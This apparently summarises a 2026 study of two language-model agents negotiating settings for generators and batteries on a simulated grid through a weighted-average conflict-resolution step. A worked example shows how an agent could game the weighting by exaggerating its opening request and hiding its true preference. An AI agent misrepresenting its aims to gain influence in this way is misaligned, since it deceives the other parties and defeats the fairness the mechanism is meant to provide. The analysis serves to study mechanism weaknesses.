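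*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that enforces its decisions. Two language-model agents request different settings for the same generators and batteries on a simulated power grid. One agent's objective is to reduce costs, and the other's is to keep fuel and battery charge in reserve. Neither has to reveal its objective, but every request must go through a conflict-resolution step before it reaches the equipment.

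In one version, that step takes a weighted average of the agents' requests over up to ten rounds. From the second round, an agent's weight is

weight = (distance from its opening request to the last average) / (distance from its current request to the last average)

An agent therefore gains influence by moving closer to the average, which rewards compromise. But the formula measures compromise from the agent's opening request, so an agent can gain by exaggerating that request.

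Suppose the cost agent wants a battery to supply 80 kilowatts and the reserve agent wants it to charge at 80, so the average is zero. If each then halves its demand, they have equal weight and the average stays at zero. Now suppose the cost agent starts by asking for 160 kilowatts, which makes the first average 40. In the next round it asks for the 80 it actually wants, while the reserve agent halves its demand to 40 as before. The cost agent's weight is 120/40 = 3, the reserve agent's is 120/80 = 1.5, and the average stays at 40 kilowatts in the cost agent's favour.

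In Poudel and colleagues' trials, each agent had a tool that calculated that agent's true preferred settings, so the trials don't show whether agents would learn to exaggerate. The battery's capacity limits how far an agent could exaggerate, but within that limit the other agent would be unlikely to notice, because the system keeps each agent's objective private.
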